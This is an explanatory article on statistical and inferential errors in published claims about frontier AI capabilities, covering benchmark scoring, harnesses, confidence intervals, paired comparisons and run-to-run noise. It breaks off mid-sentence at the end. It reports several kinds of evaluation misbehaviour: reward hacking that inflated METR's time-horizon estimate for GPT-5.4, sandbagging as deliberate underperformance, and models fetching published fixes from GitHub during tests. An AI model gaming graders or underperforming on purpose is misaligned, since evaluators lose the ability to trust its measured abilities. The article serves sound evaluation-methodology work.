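# Recurring inferential errors in published claims about what frontier AI models can do

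## What a capability claim asserts and how it is derived from test results

A capability claim is a public statement, based on test results, about what an AI model can or cannot do, alone or compared with another model or with people. Developers make such claims when they release a model, outside evaluators after testing it, and academics in papers on how AI performs in medicine, law or programming. The best-known claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Most claims are based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers.

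Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from the US defense research agency DARPA showed that the AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and funding and interest returned. Regulators and developers now also use benchmark scores as safety evidence, and many researchers object to how the scores are used. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, mainly about the limits of benchmarking.

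### From tasks to a published sentence

An evaluator starts by deciding what to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to define the ability precisely and in advance, because the definition limits what anyone can later claim from the results. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. The evaluator then picks a benchmark with good construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability named in the claim.

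A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator runs it inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, keeps its memory and handles retries. In a typical coding task, the harness shows the model a software project and a description of a bug. The model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, and the harness does so and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits a fix or uses up its budget, which is the limit on tokens (short chunks of text), time, attempts or money for the task. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and repeated attempts.

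A grader then decides whether the answer counts as correct. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a program that runs the project's tests on the repaired code. For open-ended questions, it may be a human expert or a second language model with a marking scheme. A run is one complete pass of a model through the benchmark, and the score is normally the share of tasks passed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 with the Claude Code harness on the 45 hardest tasks of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model passed 36 tasks in its first run, a score of 80%.

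The last step in making a capability claim is to put the score into words, often in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. This step is an inference, and it can go wrong even when the score is right. According to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of work at NIST, the US standards institute, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without deciding whether it describes how well the model does on exactly these questions or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of those questions, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence for a difference beyond it remains weak. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) goes further, arguing that a score is valid only for a particular interpretation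 and use, so a benchmark that supports one conclusion may fail to support the next one built on it.

### What goes into a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out the ingredients of a score as an accounting identity. In the terms used here it reads:

**score = f(model, benchmark version, harness, budget, grader) + noise**

The identity lists everything that can change a score, though Costa does not estimate the function f. A claim about the model alone assumes that the other terms are harmless or held constant. Costa also attaches a date to each observation, which matters for claims about progress.

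The *model* term in a capability claim covers a product's safeguards as well as its name. R&D World (2026) compiled scores for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two products with the same underlying weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3. Fable 5 has stricter safeguards, and when they trigger, an older model takes over partway through the task.

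The *benchmark version* matters because maintainers add, repair and remove tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test. The fitted slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, so a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to one about 2.3 times as long on the new version. Joining the two series without correcting for this difference will misstate the trend, although seven systems are too few to establish the size of the correction.

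Researchers disagree about how much the *harness* affects scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite two results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro: 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standardized harness spanned only 4.9 points. They argue from such cases that, on long tasks, the choice of harness often changes the score more than the choice between models of similar strength. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model across many benchmarks and found that the spread between AI models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

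The two sides disagree partly because of what they compare, since models of similar strength can show only a small model effect. Noise may also explain part of the disagreement. Liu and Han note that most published harness comparisons use a single run for each combination. They ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run unchanged. Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. The OpenCode harness led another by 14 points with one model, but trailed by 8 to 9 points with a different model on a larger set of tasks. A reader therefore cannot correct for the harness by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

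A score depends on the token *budget*. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute result on tasks where a model has to attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million, so a score at 10 million tokens shows only what the model did with that budget.

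The *grader* term is easy to overlook when the grader is a program. A program grades consistently, but it may check the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers five widely used configurations of agent benchmarks (which test models acting through tools over many steps) and finds no assessment of the grading that would justify reading a score of 82% as 82% of the intended ability.

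*Noise* is the chance variation left when all the other terms stay the same. Liu and Han's three runs of Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks. The selection of tasks also adds noise, because another 45 tasks of similar difficulty would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the size of this variation as the typical distance of an estimate from the true value. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and over many repetitions, intervals computed this way contain the true value 95% of the time.

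More runs and more tasks shrink the noise, but they leave the other terms where they were. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, make this explicit for a single task:

**observed score = true score + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + noise**

Classical test theory, developed for human examinees, assumes that a test score is the true score plus noise that averages to zero. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models break this assumption, because rewording a question or changing a setting can push scores consistently in one direction. An evaluator who repeats one badly worded question a thousand times will get a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the narrow confidence interval will not reveal the error.

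### Four kinds of claim and the evidence each needs

The main kinds of capability claim are "can" claims, "cannot" claims, comparisons and claims about rates, and one system card can contain all four. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not functionally replace the rare experts whom novel weapons require. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in the card, and that the model's effect on the pace of Anthropic's own AI research was in line with current trends.

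Taken literally, the claim "the model can do X" asserts that some set-up exists in which the model does X, so one genuine success proves it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check each step. Establishing that this happened requires the result, a check that it is correct, and an account of the help and resources the model had, but not a large sample of theorems. Many readers, however, take "can" to mean "does so reliably". Supporting that stronger claim requires a success rate over many representative tasks, along with the number of attempts and the cost per success.

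The claim "the model cannot do X" covers every set-up a capable user might reasonably try, including those the evaluator left out. A failed test shows only that the model did not do X with the harness, budget and prompts used. To conclude that it cannot, an evaluator needs strong elicitation, a budget large enough that increasing it no longer helps, and tasks that a capable solver could complete. The evaluator also has to rule out refusals and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Since no one can try every set-up, careful evaluators express this claim as a judgment of likelihood. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) stated that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

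A claim that model A is better than model B usually rests on the difference between their scores. That difference isolates the difference between the models only if the benchmark version, harness, budget and grader are the same for both, or if their effects cancel. It must also be large compared with the noise. The claim should name the kind of work on which A is better, as METR did when it called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR also disclosed that it relied mainly on a strong result on one task, together with information that Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview, so readers can see how narrow the direct test evidence was.

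A claim that ability is rising at a given rate needs scores from several dates on a common scale, so researchers must link successive benchmark versions through models tested on both. Harness and budget must also stay comparable, or better software around the models would be mistaken for progress in the models themselves. If the claim ties progress to a cause such as training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the same models must have figures for both the cause and the ability. Costa audited a selection of 62 systems and found only seven with both a public compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Independent sources are also scarce. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks or methods could affect most of the record.

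### Errors in both directions

Several common errors make a model look more capable than it is. Contamination occurs when information about the answers reaches the model through training or during the test. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Reward hacking is earning credit by exploiting the task or the grader instead of doing the intended work. OpenAI's guidance cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, where the first estimate of the time horizon was roughly 13 hours. It fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking. Selective reporting also inflates results, as when a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the three best results.

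Other errors make a model look less capable than it is. Weak elicitation lowers a score, and so does a safeguard that makes the model refuse harmless test questions. Broken tasks limit the highest possible score. If 10 of 200 tasks lack a file needed for the solution, a flawless model scores 95%. A faulty grader can lower the score by rejecting correct answers or raise it by accepting wrong ones. In a comparison, the direction of the error also depends on whose score is affected. For example, contamination that helps only Model B will understate Model A's advantage.

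Who is harmed by a wrong score depends on whether it overstates or understates what the model can do. A company that buys a model on an overstated score pays for work the model cannot do. For people who decide what safeguards a model needs, an understated score is more dangerous, because they may release a hazardous ability without protection. An understated score can also mislead professionals about tools they already have. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, describe a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small older model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes in its abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads the abstract would reasonably conclude that current AI cannot diagnose. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts of papers that evaluate language models draw conclusions about "AI" as a category from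 evidence about particular models.

### An announcement to check

The sections that follow apply each check to the same invented announcement. A developer releases Model A and publishes this sentence:

> Model A solves 62% of a 200-task coding benchmark and Model B 57%, so A is the better software engineer.

In counts, Model A solved 124 tasks and Model B solved 114, a difference of ten tasks or five percentage points. The developer published nothing about the number of runs, the harness, the budget or the grader. The claim is a comparison, and it takes two steps at once: from ten more solved tasks to greater ability on this kind of task, and from there to software engineering in general. A reviewer would ask:

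1. Is a difference of ten tasks in 200 large enough to distinguish from chance?
2. How much would each score change if the developer ran the benchmark again?
3. Could either model have seen the answers in training, or found them during the test?
4. Are all 200 tasks solvable, does the grader judge them correctly, and did either model earn credit through a shortcut?
5. Did the developer draw out the best performance of both models, including the competitor's?
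6. Did the two models work under equal conditions, and what other results did the developer leave unpublished?
7. Does success on these tasks justify a conclusion about software engineering?

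## Small test sets and differences too small to measure

In the invented announcement, Model A solved 124 of 200 coding tasks and Model B solved 114. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would include a different mix of problems that suit A or B, so the gap could be larger, smaller or reversed. Statisticians have long had formulas for the size of this variation, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets them out for tests of language models.

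### The standard error of one score

Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks, so the score estimates how the model would do on that population.

Suppose the model would solve a share p of the population. Each sampled task counts 1 if the model solves it and 0 if not. The variance of such a result, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of solved tasks out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

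**standard error of a score = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

Since p is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed score. For Model A this gives √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. By the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For A the interval runs from 55.3% to 68.7%. For B the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 50.1% to 63.9%.

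The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. At a score of 50%, where the standard error is largest, it is 5 points with 100 tasks, 2.2 points with 500 and 1.6 points with 1,000. Many tests of frontier models are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists SWE-bench Verified with 500 tasks, MLE-bench with 75 machine-learning competitions and the AIME mathematics contest with 15 problems. Tests are small mainly because of cost. Labelling the 510 legal documents in one contract-reading benchmark cost an estimated $2 million.

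### The standard error of a difference

A reader who has only the two published scores must treat them as independent. The variances then add:

**standard error of an unpaired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)**

The standard error of the difference between the two scores in the announcement is √(3.4² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −4.6 to 14.6 points, so we can't tell from these scores whether A is ahead.

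The developer can do better, because both models worked on the same tasks. Suppose its records show this:

| | B solved it | B failed it |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved it** | 98 | 26 |
| **A failed it** | 16 | 60 |

Give each task +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is A's lead, (26 − 16)/200 = 5 points. The 158 tasks on which the models agree all count 0, so tasks that are simply easy or hard for both no longer add noise. With b for the tasks only A solved and c for those only B solved:

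**standard error of a paired difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

The resulting standard error is 3.2 points, and the 95% interval narrows to about −1.3 to 11.3 points, which still includes zero. The 42 tasks on which the models differ split 26 to 16, and 42 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

Pairing makes a comparison more precise when the two models tend to solve the same tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's work, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. In the invented table, the correlation is 0.57. The added precision requires only that evaluators publish task-by-task results, or at least b and c.

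Those two counts can change the conclusion. If A had solved every task that B solved and ten more, the lead would still be five points, but its interval would run from 2.0 to 8.0 points, and the developer could fairly say that A does better on tasks of this kind. With counts of 26 and 16, the developer cannot say that. A critic cannot conclude that the models are equal either, since a lead of 11 points for A also fits the data.

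### How many tasks a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out before a test whether it is large enough. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference is real. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. To count as detected at the usual 95% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. Solving for the number of tasks gives:

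**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on one task) / (difference to detect)²**

In the announcement the variance per task is 0.2075 with pairing and 0.4807 without. If those values hold for other gaps too, the approximate requirements are:

| True difference | Tasks needed, paired | Tasks needed per model, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 | 380 |
| 5 points | 650 | 1,500 |
| 3 points | 1,800 | 4,200 |
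| 2 points | 4,100 | 9,400 |

With 200 paired tasks, a true lead of five points would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in three. The observed lead has to exceed 6.3 points to be significant, so a developer who publishes only significant leads will overstate a true lead of five points every time.

Miller's worked example requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. His example scores a model by the probability it assigns to the right answer, which removes the randomness of individual answers. Pass-or-fail tasks are noisier, and at the variance in the announcement, 1,000 of them would not be enough to detect a three-point difference.

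### Tasks that come in groups

All the formulas so far rest on independent tasks. Many benchmarks break this condition by asking several questions about one text, or by taking many tasks from one software project. A model that misreads the text may get all its questions wrong, so ten questions on one text carry less information than ten questions on ten texts. If every group has m tasks, the standard error grows by a factor of

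**√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. At ρ = 0 the grouping makes no difference. At ρ = 1 each group counts as a single task.

The effect varies greatly between benchmarks. Miller computed standard errors with and without the correction for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only about 10%.

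Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect by drawing many small tests from larger pools. One pool was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, generated from a template. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals computed as if the problems were independent were equally wide in both cases, so in the second case the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

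Coding tasks from one project resemble each other much less than mathematics problems from one template. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, and across 129 submitted systems Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034, against about 0.74 for the mathematics templates. Drawing a 40-task test from just two projects still raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Those 40 tasks gave about the same precision as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

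If the 200 tasks in the announcement came from 20 projects, ten from each, and ρ were 0.034, Model A's standard error would rise from 3.4 to 3.9 points. If the tasks were instead variants of 20 templates and ρ were 0.74, it would rise to about 9.5 points, the same as with 26 independent tasks. A reviewer therefore needs to know the number of sources as well as the number of tasks. For a comparison, the relevant ρ is the one for the *differences* between the models' scores, and Miller gives a formula that accounts for both pairing and grouping.

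When a benchmark has very few sources, researchers cannot estimate ρ from a new set of results alone. When Qiu drew all 40 tasks from a single project, intervals that rely on resampling whole projects never contained the true score. Researchers can instead estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark. Intervals widened using an estimate from ten other systems' public results contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time in the concentrated coding tests.

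### Very small sets and scores of zero

The normal approximation also fails when there are too few tasks. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests with known success rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's results, also did poorly.

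The failure is plainest near the ends of the scale. A model that solves 19 of 20 tasks gets a normal interval from 85% to 105%. A model that solves all 20 gets an interval of zero width, as if it could never fail. The cause is that the formula takes the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each candidate success rate with the standard error that belongs to *that* rate, and keeping the candidates that the observed score does not contradict:

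**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96**

For 19 successes out of 20, the interval runs from 76% to 99%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely and updates it with the results. They prefer the Bayesian approach for comparisons on small test sets.

Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many tasks make the normal approximation safe, because the number depends on the case. They accept it for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends it for tests with many questions, so the disagreement is about the sizes in between. The choice hardly matters for the announcement, since the Wilson interval for Model A, 55.1% to 68.4%, is almost the same as the one from the normal approximation.

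It matters a great deal when a model solves nothing, which is the usual evidence for saying that a model cannot do something. A model with true success rate p fails n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that 0 successes leave plausible is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

If a model succeeds on 0 of 20 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 14%. The bound is one-sided because no rate can be below zero. A model that succeeds 14% of the time is far from incapable, since it has a 78% chance of at least one success in ten such tasks. To put the bound below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 tasks with no successes, and even then the bound applies only to similar tasks under the same conditions.

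### Small tests in published reports

Tests of dangerous knowledge are often small because experts have to write the questions and developers keep them private. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. On a test of that size, a score of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way, so it would not show whether the model knew more or less than experts who scored 75%. Reed and colleagues also looked at reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that used versions of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it.

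TASTE, a benchmark from August 2026, measures whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. The model has to pick which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested 19 models on 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The interval around that score runs from about 50% to 70%, so Baig and colleagues describe the result as "narrowly above chance".

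The 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times, so the pairs are not independent and the real interval is probably wider. Fable 5's score was also the highest of 19. If 19 independent guessers took the test, the best would reach about 60% about 40% of the time. The evidence that human experts outperform Fable 5 is stronger. Baig and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at 77% from 85 pairs, and a simple unpaired calculation puts the experts' lead over Fable 5 between about 4 and 30 points.

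The lowest-scoring model chose correctly about 41% of the time. On 92 pairs, random guessing scores between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even that result is no evidence that the model does worse than chance.

A small test can still support a claim when the effect is large. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used only eight tasks to measure how efficiently models use computing power when they design experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval lies above 1, which would mean equal efficiency, so the data support the claim that the model beat this expert baseline. They do not support the claim that it was "more than twice as efficient", because they are also consistent with an advantage of 15%.

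### Reading error bars

Charts of benchmark results often show an error bar, a thin line through the top of each bar, which readers tend to take for the range in which the true score lies. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that most AI developers who draw error bars extend them by one standard error each way, a range that contains the true value only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is roughly twice as long. Error bars are often unlabelled as well. Arawjo found that Scale AI printed scores with an unexplained plus-or-minus figure, and that Anthropic mentioned a resampling method without stating what the bars showed. METR was the only organisation he came across that used 95% intervals as its error bars.

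Suppose Model B had solved 108 tasks, or 54%. The unpaired 95% interval for A's lead would run from −1.6 to 17.6 points, so it would include zero. Error bars of one standard error would still not overlap, running from 58.6% to 65.4% for A and from 50.5% to 57.5% for B, and most readers would take that gap as a clear win for A.

Longer error bars, which show 95% intervals, cause the opposite mistake, where readers dismiss a statistically clear difference because the bars overlap slightly. When two independent 95% intervals just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With paired data, the intervals can overlap even more and the difference can still be clear. Developers can avoid both mistakes by publishing the difference with its own interval.

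### When a benchmark is a census

A developer might reply that everyone runs the same 200 tasks, nobody sampled them for this comparison, and A solved more of them. On this view, the benchmark is a complete count and so has no sampling error.

The reply is correct for claims about the benchmark itself. In its report AI 800-3 (February 2026), NIST calls accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of tasks "generalized accuracy". The standard error derived above for a single score suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, because the tasks are then fixed and only the model's answers vary from run to run. NIST's researchers also use results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy, though it requires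 more assumptions.

So the claim "A solved ten more of these 200 tasks than B" needs no allowance for the choice of tasks. The same is true if the 200 tasks are all of a company's outstanding bugs and the company only wants to know which model fixes more of them. If the 200 tasks were instead a random sample from a fixed pool of 500, and the claim concerned only that pool, the standard error would be multiplied by √(1 − 200/500), falling from 3.4 to 2.7 points for Model A. Qiu found that leaving out such corrections made predictions of the spread wrong by 13% to 35%.

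Benchmark builders rarely draw their tasks at random from any population, so the population in Miller's formulas is imaginary. Defenders of the census view can raise this as a stronger objection, but it does not support the developer's claim. The announcement calls A "the better software engineer", which is a claim about work outside the 200 tasks, so the census view does not apply to it. If those tasks are not a fair sample of programming work, the standard error covers only part of the uncertainty about how A and B would compare on other work.

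## Variation between repeated runs

Suppose the developer in the invented announcement had run Model A through the 200 tasks five times, with no changes between runs, and the scores were 62%, 58%, 61%, 57% and 60%. The mean is 59.6%, and the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the mean, is 2.1 points. The announcement gave the highest of the five, which is a form of selective reporting. If the developer had published the fourth run instead, A would have tied with B at 57%.

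### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of draws. If one token differs, the model continues from different text, so everything after it may differ too.

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the software picks.

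*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same task from the Django web framework. At temperature zero, both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

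Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between repeated runs. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it cut one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test, and can turn a task the model solves 60% of the time into one that it always solves or always fails.

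A model's score on a single long task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model attempted the same task repeatedly from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

### Which part of the variance shrinks

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. With n tasks and K runs:

**variance of a score = (task part + repetition part / K) / n**

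The *task part* measures how much the model's success rate differs from task to task. The *repetition part* is the variance in the result of a single attempt at a given task, averaged over the tasks. Running each task more times shrinks only the repetition part, while adding tasks shrinks both.

If Model A always solved the same 124 tasks and never the other 76, every run would give 62%, but a new set of 200 tasks would give a different score. If A instead had a 62% chance of solving each task, all the variation in its score would come from chance differences between runs.

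The five runs of A lie between these extremes. Squaring their standard deviation (0.0207 as a fraction) and multiplying by 200 gives a repetition part of 0.086. The total variance per task in the published run is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, so the task part is 0.150.

For A's lead over B, the paired variance per task was 0.2075. If B varies as much between runs as A does, repetition accounts for 0.172 of that and the tasks for only about 0.036, because the two models tend to find the same tasks hard. The standard errors are then:

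| Runs of each model | Standard error of A's score | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |

Repeated runs make it much easier to detect a difference between two models, but they do little to improve the precision of either model's score. With five runs of each model, a true lead of five points would reach statistical significance about three times in four, instead of one time in three.

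*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between repeated runs usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of tasks does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach statistical significance. Pairing the results and averaging over many runs lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

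Five scores give only a rough estimate of the split. The true standard deviation behind A's scores could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.5 points, where 3.5 is the maximum for independent attempts at this success rate. Task-by-task records give a better estimate because they show which tasks A solved in some runs and failed in others. They also show changes that cancel out in the total, like the flipped outcomes in Liu and Han's repeated runs.

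When a developer publishes "59.6% ± 2.1", the 2.1 is the standard deviation between runs, which readers can mistake for the uncertainty of the mean. The standard error of the five-run mean is 0.9 points if the claim concerns only these 200 tasks, and 2.9 points if it concerns tasks of this kind in general. Wang criticizes evaluators who report the spread between runs as the only measure of noise, because it leaves out the variation due to the choice of tasks.

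The same limit applies to published advice on the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median standard deviation, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These run counts are enough to support a claim about the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not about programming in general.

### Reported gains that disappeared

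Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined what happens when researchers overlook variation between runs. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, made small open models better at mathematics. Many tested their models on AIME'24, a contest with only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to the score.

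Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models 20 times each with different seeds. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but most in their main results table are between 2 and 9 points on AIME'24 and below 2 points on a 500-problem test. They then retested the published methods under one set-up, running each model ten times on the small contests.

The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24. Open-RS1, a version with extra reinforcement learning, averaged 28.9%, although the developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Of the starting model's retrained versions, only DeepScaleR, at 37.0% on AIME'24, showed robust gains across benchmarks.

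Two other versions did better on AIME'24 but not significantly so on the following year's contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that training had tuned the models too closely to existing tests. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the choice of problems could also produce this pattern. The models are small and date from 2025, so the numbers do not apply to current frontier models, but scores on a 30-problem test will be noisy for any model with a middling success rate.

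### Differences that repetition does not average out

Prompt format, hardware, memory and time limits also change scores, and those shifts stay in the average however many runs it covers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's average score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between clusters. Hardware probably explains only part of that gap. If each average covers ten runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points, the highest and lowest of the five averages would differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

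The wording of a task also affects accuracy. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University rewrote each task in five ways that imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Accuracy on the reworded tasks was between 76% and 96% of its original level, depending on the model, according to the study's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

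For agents, the computers that run the test can affect the score as much as the model does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded its recommended resources, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, the infrastructure error rate was 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

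Raising the resources to as much as three times the recommended level prevented crashes but did not clearly raise the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the model could now install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory.

A resource limit can favour one model over another. On a statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which exhausted the memory under a tight limit. Others wrote the calculation from scratch and needed far less memory. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where tasks use fewer resources. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

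Time limits have a similar effect when a slow server uses up some of the model's time. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure by how much. They suggest spreading runs over several days and being sceptical of leads below 3 points until the developers have documented and matched their set-ups.

### Success at least once and success every time

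Repeated attempts can support two very different statements about the same model. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then over k attempts:

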